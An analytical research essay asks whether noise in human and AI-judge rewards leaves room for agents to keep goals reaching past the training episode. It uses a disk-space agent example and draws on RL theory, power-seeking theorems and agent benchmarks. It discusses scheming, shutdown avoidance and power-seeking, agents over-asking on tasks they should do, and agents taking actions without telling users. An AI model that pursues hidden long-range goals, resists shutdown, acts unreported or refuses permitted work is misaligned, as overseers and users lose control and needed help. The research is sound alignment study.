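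A language model, not a person, gave these scores. For safety, it was instructed to penalise risky actions taken without the user's permission. For helpfulness, it was instructed to expect agents to work on their own and ask only when necessary. Whether caution raises the overall score therefore depends on how a developer combines the two scores. If they count equally, the cautious prompt raises the overall score by 0.37 on average, but if only helpfulness counts, it lowers it by 0.03.

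| Grading rule | Acting without asking | Asking or holding back |
|---|---|---|
| AgentBench database tasks, described by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian | Full credit if the final state is right, even by luck | No credit unless the task gets finished |
| Liu and colleagues, task the agent should do | Pass | Fail |
| Liu and colleagues, task it should not do | Fail | Pass |
| Bonagiri and colleagues, safety | 0 to 2 if the action was risky | 3 |
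| Zhang, Knox and Choi | Share of users who get the answer they expected; wins ties | The same share after a question; loses ties |

### Do agents hold back when an action is irreversible?

The behaviour of trained agents gives indirect evidence about what training rewarded. AgentAbstain tested 17 models on pairs of tasks, one that the agent should carry out and one where it should hold back. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out, but only 59.1% of those where they should hold back. The best model got both tasks in a pair right 59.5% of the time. Not every model leaned towards action, as Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly better at holding back (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%).

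The agents were also no more careful when a task would change something. The judge classified 63.0% of their responses as refusals on the flawed tasks that involved a change and 62.0% on the flawed tasks that only required a report. But this comparison mixes easily reversed changes with permanent ones, and the two groups of tasks differed in other ways.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, compared reversible and irreversible versions of the same action. Users asked agents to do things such as cancel a reservation under a name that matched two reservations. In one version, cancelling was final. In the other, the agent had a tool for restoring the record, and could see in the tool description that the action could be undone. Of the 13 agents tested, several that had held back acted more often when they could undo the action. The increase was 21 to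 44 percentage points for four of them in one variant of the task, and 29 to 38 points for three in another.

So reversibility does affect some agents, but they seldom told the user what had happened, which is also needed for a reversible action to be useful. When search results included one record and a reference to a second, 12 of the 13 agents sometimes went ahead with the reversible action. Eleven of those 12 told the user about the other record in no more than half of the runs in which they acted. Users have little reason to restore a reservation if they don't know the agent may have cancelled the wrong one, or to restore an archive that the disk-space agent never mentions.

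Newer models were more careful when they had a sign that something might be wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra always looked up the second record when the search mentioned it, and then never took the irreversible action. But when the search returned only one record and gave no sign of another, they took it in 93% to 100% of runs.

Some new models are too cautious in other settings. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, gave models 4,320 written problems on tasks such as scheduling meetings and choosing flats. Half the problems gave enough information to act on, and the rest required a question or a change to the constraints. GPT-6 Astra made 303 of its 321 errors on problems where it should have acted. Its error rate was 14% on those problems and less than 1% on the others. Claude 5 Sonnet made 468 of its 551 errors on the problems where it should have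 acted.

The wording of the instructions explains part of this. When Li, Lin and colleagues specified what each kind of response had to contain, using a separate set of pairs, Astra made both decisions correctly in 98% of pairs, up from 77%. If prompt wording can change the results this much, behaviour in these tests is a poor guide to the size of the margins in training.

None of these agent studies measures the reward margin between two answers that differ only in whether the user can undo the action. Zhao and colleagues varied reversibility but measured how often agents acted. The safety rubric used by Bonagiri and colleagues comes closer, giving a risky action 1 if it is likely to cause mild and often reversible harm and 0 if it is likely to cause severe and often irreversible harm. But the rubric combines reversibility with the size of the loss, so the one-point gap can't be attributed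 to reversibility alone. A more direct test would compare a reward model's scores for two records that are identical except that the agent moves files to a recoverable folder in one and erases them in the other.

### Consequences the rater never sees

Collecting more labels will reveal a preference hidden by noise, but not a consequence that raters neither see nor anticipate, because such a consequence doesn't affect their labels.

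Suppose some users will need an old installer in November. Raters who knew this would choose the archive over deletion 55% of the time, a margin of −0.2 for deletion. The actual raters judge in June without thinking of that need, and they choose deletion 52.5% of the time, a margin of 0.1. This bias is systematic, so more labels would make the estimate of 0.1 more precise but wouldn't correct it.

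More careful reading may not help either, because the raters may have understood everything they were shown. The developer would have to tell them how often users want deleted files back, or wait until November to collect the labels. Zhang, Knox and Choi moved the judgment two turns later. That is late enough to find out what a user meant, but not whether the user will miss a deleted file.

A consequence that raters don't see doesn't necessarily give the agent slack. In this example, the labels favour deletion by 0.1, so an agent that archives still loses reward. Better data would make the reward model penalise archiving more reliably, even though informed raters would have preferred it.

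Reward slack appears when two answers differ only in a consequence the rater cannot see. Suppose one agent copies old installers to an external drive before deleting them, and another only deletes them. Both report that they removed the old installers and freed 12 gigabytes. A rater who reads only the reports has no reason to prefer either, so the labels split evenly without anyone making a mistake, and a perfectly trained reward model gives both reports the same score. An agent could therefore make the copy every time to serve a goal for next year, without losing any reward.

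Showing the grader what the agent did could remove this slack, but collecting more labels on the same reports never would. ToolEmu's safety grader, for example, reads the agent's actions as well as its final message, so it could detect which agent made a copy.

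## Does reinforcement learning pass over small reward differences?

The fifth premise is that whatever the reward model failed to learn does not affect the policy. This would be true if the reward model gave deletion and the archive exactly the same score. But a shortage of labels usually leaves an accidental margin between the scores, and the policy then trains on that margin. Depending on the training method, a margin of 0.1 can have almost no effect on the agent's behaviour or determine it almost completely.

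### Label noise becomes a fixed error

Raters' judgments vary, but a trained reward model normally gives the same answer the same score every time. Label noise affects the model's weights during training, and the weights are then fixed. If that noise creates an accidental margin in favour of archiving old installers, the margin recurs whenever the policy is given a request about them, for as long as the developer keeps that reward model.

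Suppose the true margin is 0.1 in favour of deletion for many different folders, and the reward model estimates it with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.5, roughly what one would get from only 16 labels. The reward model scores archiving higher whenever the error is below −0.1, which happens on 42% of prompts. The average size of its margins, regardless of direction, is about 0.41, four times the true margin. The policy is therefore trained on preferences that are on average stronger than the raters' own, and many of them favour the wrong action.

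If the errors are independent across prompts and the policy learns one habit for all folders, the errors average out. Over 1,000 prompts, the average margin would be 0.1, give or take 0.016, and training would favour deletion. (A policy that learned each prompt separately would learn to archive on 42% of them.) If the reward model makes the same error on every prompt, more prompts don't help, and there is a 42% chance that it favours the archive everywhere. Most real cases probably lie in between:

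| Share of the error variance common to all prompts | Chance that the average push is wrong |
|---|---|
| 0% | almost none |
| 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 50% | 39% |
| 100% | 42% |

So even a modest shared error is enough to make the direction of a small preference unreliable. The bias towards long answers is one such error, and others come from the base model, the language model that the developer turns into a reward model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models trained from different base models with identical data and settings. Their scores still favoured systematically different values, and the differences matched those between the base models. Malik and colleagues found that reward models rank text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do, whichever preference data they were trained on. Neither project tested caution,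 but the same labels could plausibly produce different margins for the installers depending on the base model.

Developers sometimes replace reward models. New labels bring new sampling errors, which may partly cancel out over several versions. An error inherited from the base model would persist until the developer changed the base model too.

The effects of an accidental reward can spread widely before anyone notices them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. A reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality had also favoured answers containing creature words. OpenAI applied the reward only when training that personality, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the personality. The company removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before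 anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4. This error came from a badly aimed reward rather than noisy labels, but reinforcement learning optimizes accidental and intended rewards alike.

### Why a small margin may barely move the policy

In the usual methods, the policy writes several answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The gradient gives the direction and size of that update. Take the simplest possible policy, which deletes the folder with probability p and otherwise archives it, and has a single adjustable number, the log-odds of deletion. Its average reward rises with that number at the rate

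Δ × p(1 − p)

When the agent chooses each option half the time, the rate is 0.025 for a margin of 0.1 and 0.25 for a margin of 1, so the smaller margin needs about ten times as many updates to change the agent's behaviour by the same amount. The rate also falls when the agent rarely tries one of the options. If it deletes only 1% of the time, the rate for a margin of 0.1 is 0.001.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general version of this. For rewards between −1 and 1, the size of a prompt's expected gradient is at most

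6 × L × γ × (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3)

Here L is the length of the answer in tokens, γ measures how strongly the model's outputs respond to changes in its parameters, and the standard deviation is that of the reward across the answers the policy might give to that prompt. If those answers all earn nearly the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, even if a much better answer exists. The same holds for PPO, a widely used training algorithm. Adam, the standard method for scaling updates, doesn't solve the problem. It rescales the update for a whole batch of prompts, so a prompt with almost constant rewards still contributes very little compared with the others.

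They tested this on seven text-generation datasets with GPT-2 and T5-base, which are small models by current standards. Three of the datasets had many prompts with low, nearly constant rewards, and reinforcement learning did little to raise them. Higher learning rates and more random sampling didn't fix this. Training first on examples of good answers did help, and on some datasets 1% of the examples gave 96% of the reward reached with the full set. In the disk-space case, those examples would partly determine whether the agent ever tries both options, which it must do for the difference in reward to affect training.

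*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later extended the result to the choice of reward model. It proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the variance of the reward to the power −1/3. If the variance is 100 times smaller, this minimum time is 4.6 times longer. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly but scores the answers close together can therefore train a policy more slowly than an inaccurate one that spreads the scores out. Experiments on models with up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory. Even if a reward model learned the 0.1 margin perfectly, contrary to the fourth premise, the policy might hardly respond to it within a normal training run.

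These theorems concern prompts on which all the likely answers score about the same. Answers to a real disk-space request also differ in accuracy, length and tone. The resulting differences in score keep the gradient from vanishing, but they also obscure the small margin. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 1, and the agent writes eight answers to a request, four that delete and four that archive. The deleting answers will have the higher average score only 56% of the time. Over 100 such requests, that rises to 92%, and over 1,000 it is nearly certain. Sampling noise therefore slows the learning of a small preference but doesn't prevent it, much like independent errors in labels. It is also cheaper to overcome than label errors, because the developer can sample more answers from the policy without paying raters.

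A preference can still go unlearned if training ends early or skips the relevant prompts. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained agents on tasks such as planning, web navigation and running code, and sorted the prompts into six groups by how much the reward varied between attempts. The task's contribution to the update grew steadily with that variation. Two other terms, a penalty for drifting from the starting model and a term that encourages varied output, together contributed the same amount in all six groups. They therefore made up almost the whole update on the prompts where the reward varied least.

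To fix this, they ranked prompts by reward variance at each step and trained only on the top ones, which improved performance across the tasks. If one folder gives a reward spread of 0.05 and an otherwise identical folder gives 0.5, the first has a hundredth of the variance, and its prompt would be among the first dropped. Filtering this way discards prompts on which the cautious and decisive answers earn nearly the same reward and nothing else varies. The agent's behavior on those prompts would then depend on the starting model and on what the agent learned from other prompts.

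### Why it may decide the outcome anyway

The results on gradients say how fast the policy moves. Where it ends up, if training runs long enough, depends mainly on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives answer y, π(y) for the probability that the trained policy gives it, and R(y) for its reward. The policy maximises

average of R(y) − β × average of log(π(y) / π₀(y))

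where both averages are over the policy's own answers, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero, while keeping the probabilities' sum at 1, gives

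log π(y) = log π₀(y) + R(y)/β + a constant

The constant is the same for every answer, so it cancels when one compares two of them. The best policy therefore takes the starting model's odds of deleting rather than archiving and multiplies them by e^(Δ/β). For a margin of 0.1:

| β | Odds of deletion multiplied by | Deletion rate, starting from 50% | Deletion rate, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
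| 1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 0.04 | 12 | 92% | 11% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 99.3% | 60% |
| 0.001 | more than 10⁴³ | almost 100% | almost 100% |

At β = 1, a policy that starts at even odds ends up deleting as often as raters prefer deletion. With a small enough β, it deletes almost every time, even if only a slight majority of raters prefer deletion. Accidental errors in the reward are amplified in the same way. If an error makes the reward for archiving 0.4 higher than the reward for deleting, and β is 0.1, the policy archives 98% of the time.

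In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use the case of β = 0.001, which they describe as a common value, to argue that the loss of variety often seen after reinforcement learning follows from the objective itself. *PrAg-PO* (2026), a project on mathematical reasoning, treated 0.04 as a large value. It delayed the collapse of training but lowered accuracy considerably, which gives developers a reason to keep the penalty weak. These values can't be carried over directly to rewards in log-odds, because the effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. If a developer halves all the scores, a β of 0.02 has the same effect as 0.04 did before.

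*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the policy's move towards one answer to maximising average reward, and the penalty only opposes that move. Without any penalty, the best policy would delete every time, whether the margin was 1 or 0.0001.

The two bodies of theory are compatible. For the simple policy with one adjustable number, the full gradient is

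p(1 − p) × [Δ − β × (change in log-odds since the start)]

At the start of training the policy has not yet changed, so β has no effect and the policy moves at the slow rate set by Δ. A small β only lets it keep moving for longer before the penalty stops it. With a margin of 0.1, an agent may have hardly changed after brief training but would nearly always delete after much longer training on the same reward.

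If two answers earn exactly the same reward, the formula leaves the starting odds unchanged at any β. But exact ties are rare, and a bias shared by the raters can break them. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined 6,874 pairs of answers from the HelpSteer dataset that human raters had scored as equally correct. The raters still tended to find the more typical text more helpful, meaning the text to which a pretrained language model assigns a higher likelihood. If the reward includes α times the log of that likelihood, the best policy raises the starting model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the power is 2, and a model that starts out archiving 60% of the time would end up archiving 69% of the time. With the same α and β = 0.02, the power is 6 and the figure is 92%. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates a larger α, about 0.6, but that estimate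 applies to the average log-likelihood per token, so it can't be used directly for whole answers.

Deployed models show strong preferences where none is called for. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when a prompt called for a choice among equally good options, models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. On some prompts, the gap between options was more than 14 in log-odds, or over a million to one. The researchers link this to the training that turns a base model into an assistant. That training includes imitating example answers as well as reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show that small reward differences were responsible. But it makes it unlikely that trained models are generally indifferent between equally good answers.

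### Dividing by the spread of rewards

Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which largely erases the difference between large and small margins on some prompts. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, often eight. Each answer then gets an advantage, which determines how strongly the update favours or discourages it:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

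Suppose four answers delete, four archive, and the rewards of the two kinds differ only by the margin of 0.1. The standard deviation is 0.05, so the deleting answers get an advantage of +1 and the archiving answers get −1. With a margin of 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the advantages are the same, so the smaller margin doesn't slow training in this example. However, Razin, Wang and colleagues report that low reward variance slowed training in experiments with methods that included GRPO, so dividing by the standard deviation doesn't seem to solve the problem in general.

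Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges errors in the same way. If all eight answers archive the folder equally well but their wording makes the reward model's scores differ by a few hundredths, those differences also become advantages of around 1. But when the answers differ in many other ways and the standard deviation is already close to 1, the division changes little, and a margin of 0.1 still contributes only about 0.1 to the advantage.

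Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, tested training without the division. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 real user prompts, with a Bradley–Terry reward model and eight answers per prompt. Removing the division raised the win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on a set of creative writing prompts. It made no real difference on mathematics problems, where an automatic check gave a reward of 0 or 1. Their explanation is that a reward consists of real quality plus noise, and that dividing by the total spread magnifies the noise most on prompts where real quality barely varies. The ablation shows that the division does harm on average with such reward models. It doesn't show what the division does to a consistent margin of 0.1, because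 they did not test small preferences separately.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that when rewards are 0 or 1, GRPO's update for a prompt points from the failed answers to the successful ones, with a weight equal to the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, uses the standard deviation squared as the weight. DAPO, another variant, discards groups whose standard deviation is zero because every answer passed or every answer failed. Such groups have no effect on what the policy learns, and with eight answers per prompt they made up 44% of groups on a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems.

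The same arithmetic limits what an agent can learn when it nearly always picks the same action. If the disk-space agent deletes 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight will contain no deletion. Even if deleting earned a far higher reward than archiving, those groups would give the policy no information about the difference. If the agent chose each option half the time, less than 1% of groups would lack one of them. This kind of slack depends on how rarely the agent tries the alternative, not on disagreement between raters.

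In some projects, disagreement between people does reach the policy directly. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that recommend films, trained on Reddit threads in which an average of about five people had answered each request. The existing method rewarded each recommended list for matching the suggestions of one of those people. The choice of person accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages, and in 55% of the comparisons no list received any reward. Rewarding a list for matching anyone's suggestions cut the share of comparisons without a reward to 12%, and training then reached the old method's 2,000-step result in 25% to 53% of the steps. The final results were much closer when both versions trained until they stopped improving, as one would expect if independent noise mostly slows training.

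They also explain when dividing by the group's standard deviation is dangerous. Suppose the reward is the share of people who named a film, and only one of 40 did. If a single list in the group contains that film, the standard deviation is tiny, and after the division that one vote counts as much as a film that all 40 named. With rewards of 0 or 1 and groups of eight lists, the scaling stays within a factor of about 1.5. Their smallest model did better with the division under both kinds of reward once they controlled the length of the lists. This result is hard to reconcile with the 2025 ablation, though the tasks and the kinds of noise were different.

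### AI judges and automatic checks

In 2026, much of the reward comes from language models acting as judges or from programs that check the result. Unlike a typical reward model, a judge may score the same answer differently each time. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three language models grade 60 group travel plans. The models graded each plan several times unchanged and in 55 reworded versions. Even with random sampling switched off, two of the three judges gave different scores to identical text. The third, Gemini-3-Flash, scored identical text consistently but was as sensitive to wording as the others. For the better plans, scores across reworded versions had a standard deviation of roughly 0.8 to 1.1 points on a 1-to-10 scale.

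They also give a formula for the chance that GRPO pushes in the right direction for an answer one standard deviation from the group's average quality. With a group of G answers and independent, normally distributed errors, it is

Φ(√SNR / √(1 − 1/G))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and SNR is the variance of real quality within the group divided by the variance of the judge's errors. If four answers delete, four archive, the real gap is 0.1 points and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, this gives 52%. Errors that vary from one grading to the next will average out over enough prompts. A judge's reaction to particular wording won't if the agent always phrases its archive reports in the same way.

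Judges also share biases that shift their scores in the same direction. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes a benchmark for several such biases, including preferences for long answers, specific details such as numbers, and answers that seem to have majority support. A report that the agent "freed 12.4 gigabytes" might easily gain more than 0.1 from the preference for numbers.

An automatic check gives the same verdict each time but may be consistently wrong. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems whose reference answers were all wrong. It scored 8–10% lower than with correct answers, about as low as a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. Earlier researchers had reported a much smaller loss, but at least 16% of their supposedly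 wrong answers were right. With half of the answers wrong, methods meant to correct for noise did no better than plain GRPO. Zhu and Kang note that several of these methods assume random errors, whereas a wrong reference answer misleads the policy every time the question comes up. They also found mistakes in ordinary data, in 372 of 600 human-written database queries, and training on the uncorrected set lowered accuracy by 5–12%.

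For the disk-space agent, a check that rejects archiving outright gives deletion a very large margin. A check that tests only whether some space is free gives both answers a reward of 1, which is an exact tie unless one option fails slightly more often. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that any advantage in pass rate outweighs closeness to the starting model when β is small enough. If compressing the files times out on 2% of attempts and deleting never does, the average reward gap is 0.02, which at β = 0.001 multiplies the odds of deletion by almost 500 million.

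If both options always pass, the fifth premise is right about that prompt. The reward favors neither option, so the best policy archives with the same probability as the starting model. Training on other prompts could still change that probability, just as rewards for one personality changed how often OpenAI's models mentioned goblins in all the other personalities.

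## Could goals that reach past the episode survive in this slack?

If the disk-space agent can archive old installers without losing reward, it has room to act on a goal for next year. That doesn't mean training would give it such a goal. The first premise, that a beyond-episode goal favours keeping options open, must also be true, and something must make training produce that goal rather than one limited to the episode.

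### What training penalises

Training can only respond to what has happened by the time it updates the model. Carlsmith points out that training therefore never directly pushes a model towards a goal that extends beyond the episode, and it penalises such a goal only when the goal reduces reward within the episode.

In his example, a model has five minutes to solve a maths problem. If it cares about the problem being solved at any time, it might spend the five minutes writing a letter that urges the world to solve it within the next century. The letter earns no reward, so training pushes against whatever produced it. But if the model simply works on the problem, it behaves the same way as a model that cares only about the next five minutes and earns the same reward.

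Suppose the disk-space agent has the goal of keeping the user's files recoverable next year. This goal doesn't affect its reward on tasks involving personal notes, but lowers it by 0.1 on tasks involving old installers. If one task in a hundred involves old installers, the goal lowers the average reward per task by 0.001.

Long training can turn even a margin of 0.1 into a firm habit, so the agent may eventually lose its extra caution and learn to delete installers. But the updates act on what the agent does with installers, so its goal could survive if it treats them as an exception and still wants everything else to be recoverable.

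### Do most goals favour keeping options open?

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of the first premise. They model an environment as a set of states with possible moves between them. A reward function gives each state a value, which the agent collects at every step it spends there. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, a number between 0 and 1, so a higher γ means a more patient agent.

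In a simple version of the disk-space task, deleting leads to a state where the files are gone for good. Archiving leads to a state where the agent can keep the archive, restore the files or delete them after all. If the three states are worth 0, 1 and 2 in some order, there are six possible reward functions:

| Files gone | Archive kept | Files restored | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | delete |
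| 2 | 0 | 1 | delete |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | archive |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | archive |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | archive |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | archive if γ is above 0.5, otherwise delete |

In the last row, deleting earns 1 at every step, while archiving earns 0 once and then 2 at every later step. A patient agent therefore prefers archiving in this row, so archiving wins four to two overall. An impatient agent prefers deleting, which makes the count three to three.

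The theorem generalises this count. It applies when the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after the other, once the states are relabelled, and when the agent can reach those futures only through these two actions. Then, if any reward function's values are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffles favour the action with more options as favour the other. This holds for every γ. Turner and colleagues suggest that, for most reward functions, a robot crossing a room would avoid immediately breaking a vase, because breaking it would leave the robot fewer options.

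They also say these symmetries are hard to satisfy, and the real disk-space task probably lacks them. Deleting frees more space than archiving, and the agent or user could fill that space with something that would not otherwise fit, so each action opens some options and closes others.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, shows that such trade-offs limit what anyone can predict about agents with randomly generated goals. If one action makes possible everything that another does and more, such an agent is more likely to choose the first. But he also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of choices in a way that predicts what these agents will prefer.

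Tarsney's proof uses an example that works with as few as three outcomes. One action lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two at 50% each. The other action lets it raise any one outcome to 60%, leaving the others at 20% each. An agent satisfied by two of the three outcomes prefers to rule out the third, which gives it a 100% chance of success instead of 80%. An agent satisfied by only one prefers to raise that outcome's probability, which gives it a 60% chance instead of 50%. He thinks the idea of convergent goals is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, and an agent choosing what to do with a folder is very far from that.

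Whose options stay open also matters, because the theorem concerns the agent's own future choices, while archiving and asking leaves the choice to the user. This suits an agent that wants the user to be satisfied next year. But an agent that wants every file to survive might do better to make a copy without asking, and one that wants disk space for itself might do better to delete. The first premise is therefore true of some goals that reach past the episode and false of others.

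Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the counting method. Turner and colleagues usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, which is why most reward functions favour avoiding it. Thorstad replaces that state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent also can't leave, where it does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, yet a sensible agent would presumably see little difference between Dreamland and being switched off. Similarly, someone could describe the deleted folder as a thousand trivially different disk states and get a count that favours deletion.

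He also doubts that such a count predicts how a trained agent will behave. If a person values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, adding blackmail and murder to their options creates many more harmful ways to shuffle their values, but doesn't make them more likely to turn criminal. This is because upbringing makes some values far more likely than others, and training may do the same for an agent. Turner and colleagues acknowledge part of this point, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

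Another objection is that the theorem assumes an optimal agent. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) weakened that assumption in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They found the same tendency to seek power in many decision-making procedures, including some far from optimal, as long as changing the agent's target can easily redirect its choices. But that target still needn't be the training reward. Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that trained policies generally don't try to get reward.

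### Which goals are compatible with training?

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) brought training into the theory. It defines the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the trained agent's actions were the best available in every situation it met during training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the set includes both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level".

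They then imagine the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on but can never return to anything it saw in training. Training places no limits on how much the agent values these new states. If a compatible goal favours shutdown, swapping the value of being shut down with the value of another state that the agent could visit repeatedly produces a goal that is still compatible with training but favours carrying on. If there are n such states, at least n/(n+1) of the compatible goals avoid shutdown, or 90% when n is 9. The proof assumes that the agent is patient and that no state has a negative value.

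Under this strict definition, a single installers task can rule out the goal of keeping every file recoverable. If the goal favours archiving the installers and the trained agent deletes them, the goal is incompatible with training.

Slack relaxes the definition. Let τ be the largest shortfall in average reward that training leaves uncorrected. The relaxed set contains every goal whose pursuit earns an average reward within τ of the maximum. A goal that loses 0.1 reward on one task in a hundred falls 0.001 short of the maximum average, so it belongs to the set if τ is at least 0.001.

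Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved a closely related result in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They scale total reward in each situation to between 0 and 1, and suppose that pursuing the wrong goal reduces reward in only a share α of training situations. It then reduces average reward by at most α. If α is no larger than the tolerance, a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere still counts as nearly optimal in training, even if it does badly after deployment. Their tolerance represents the limits of optimisation rather than noise in the labels, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

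However, label noise often creates an accidental margin, so it doesn't act purely as a tolerance. If the reward model favours deletion by 0.4 when the true margin is 0.1, an agent that keeps the installers loses more reward than it would under the true margin. If the model favours the archive by 0.4, the agent is rewarded for keeping them, and an agent that follows the raters' true preference loses reward. Noise can therefore remove goals from the set as well as add them. It enlarges the set in the way the argument requires only if the scores are nearly equal, or if training stops before a small difference has much effect.

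### Why a beyond-episode goal in particular?

Slack allows flawed goals of every kind. Suppose that 20 goals are compatible with perfectly strict training, and that four of them reach past the episode. If slack adds 30 more, six of which reach past the episode, the share of beyond-episode goals stays at 20%. The other additions might include a fondness for compressed files or a dislike of empty folders, neither of which need concern anything after the episode.

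Krakovna and Kramar make their prediction by assuming that the agent's goal is drawn at random from the goals compatible with training. They list this as a simplifying assumption that later work should examine. Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't assume a random draw, and claim only that training could produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal. Without that assumption, something other than slack has to make a goal that reaches past the episode more likely than one confined to it.

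Carlsmith's main reason to expect beyond-episode goals is that goals don't come with time limits by default. "Solve the maths problem I've been given" includes no five-minute limit, and making a model indifferent to everything after those five minutes may take extra work. A model may also not think in calendar time. The disk-space agent might learn to finish within 100 commands, but a week can pass between two of them while it waits for a user to reply. Carlsmith thinks this mismatch makes beyond-episode goals more likely, because only a limit in calendar time would keep a goal within the episode.

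Developers may also encourage long-range goals on purpose, for example by rewarding decisions that look good for a company's long-term profit. Or a model may start with a messy mix of habits and impulses and later work out what it "really wants", and those goals could have no time limit. Carlsmith puts less weight on this last possibility, since many people who reflect on their goals still choose short-term ones.

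However, a goal can end with the episode even if it doesn't mention time. A model can aim to answer honestly without aiming for any later effect of its answer, and an agent that aims to follow the user's instructions has met its goal once it has followed them. Many of the goals that developers try to teach are of this kind, which weakens the argument that goals reach past the episode because they lack time limits.

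Pursuing long-range goals also takes effort. An agent that works out how each command will affect the user's files next year spends time on something that earns no reward, and Carlsmith expects training to penalise this. He suggests that developers could increase the penalty by putting models under more time pressure. But the wasted time might be too small for training to correct.

Training could also favour a beyond-episode goal because of the behaviour the goal produces. A model that wants power later has a reason to earn high reward now, so a longer-range goal might improve its score. But training changes a model in tiny steps, and each step has to raise the reward. Carlsmith illustrates the problem with a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family. It's hard to see what tiny change to his brain would make him care chiefly about the distant future, and caring about next week as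 well as today might not improve his performance at all. Carlsmith doesn't rule this route out, because intuitions about small steps in a high-dimensional space are unreliable.

In 2023 Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model somewhat better than humans, trained by standard methods on long, varied tasks. Scheming requires a goal that reaches past the episode, so his estimate for such goals must be at least as high. The 25% figure is subjective, and none of his reasons for it involve disagreement between raters.

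### Training on cases where the goals diverge

If two goals earn almost the same reward, a developer can look for situations where their rewards differ more. For a model that may want gold coins for all time, Carlsmith suggests offering a choice between coins now and more coins after the episode, and penalising the model if it waits.

In a version for the disk-space agent, the user might ask it to erase a former client's confidential records and keep no copies. An agent that wants all data to be recoverable next year would have to disobey, and almost every rater would object. If the margin is 3, raters choose erasure 95% of the time, so about ten labels are enough to detect the preference despite the noise.

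Such cases may need to be fairly common. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained simulated mice to find cheese in mazes where it was usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training, the mice tended to head for the corner and ignore the cheese unless it was elsewhere in about 10% of the training mazes. The threshold was also about 10% in a second task, with keys and chests, and about 1% in a third, with cheese on a dish.

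They then tried methods that find and train more often on situations with high regret, meaning a large gap between the best possible reward and what the policy earns. With cheese in the corner, all of these methods worked when 1% of mazes were informative. The most advanced one worked on all three tasks even when only one maze in 100,000 was informative, provided it could calculate the best possible reward exactly. When it had to estimate that reward, it did worse on the keys and chests task than ordinary training did.

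A search for high regret would pass over the installers, where the most the agent can lose is 0.1. It would find the confidential records only if the developer's range of training situations included something like them. The method also assumes that the reward is reliable in the cases it finds. Even then, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove only that the policy's reward after deployment falls short by no more than the tolerance. A wrong goal that loses very little reward in every situation the developer can construct would still meet that standard. The agent might also learn only a narrow rule, such as keeping no copies when the user forbids them.

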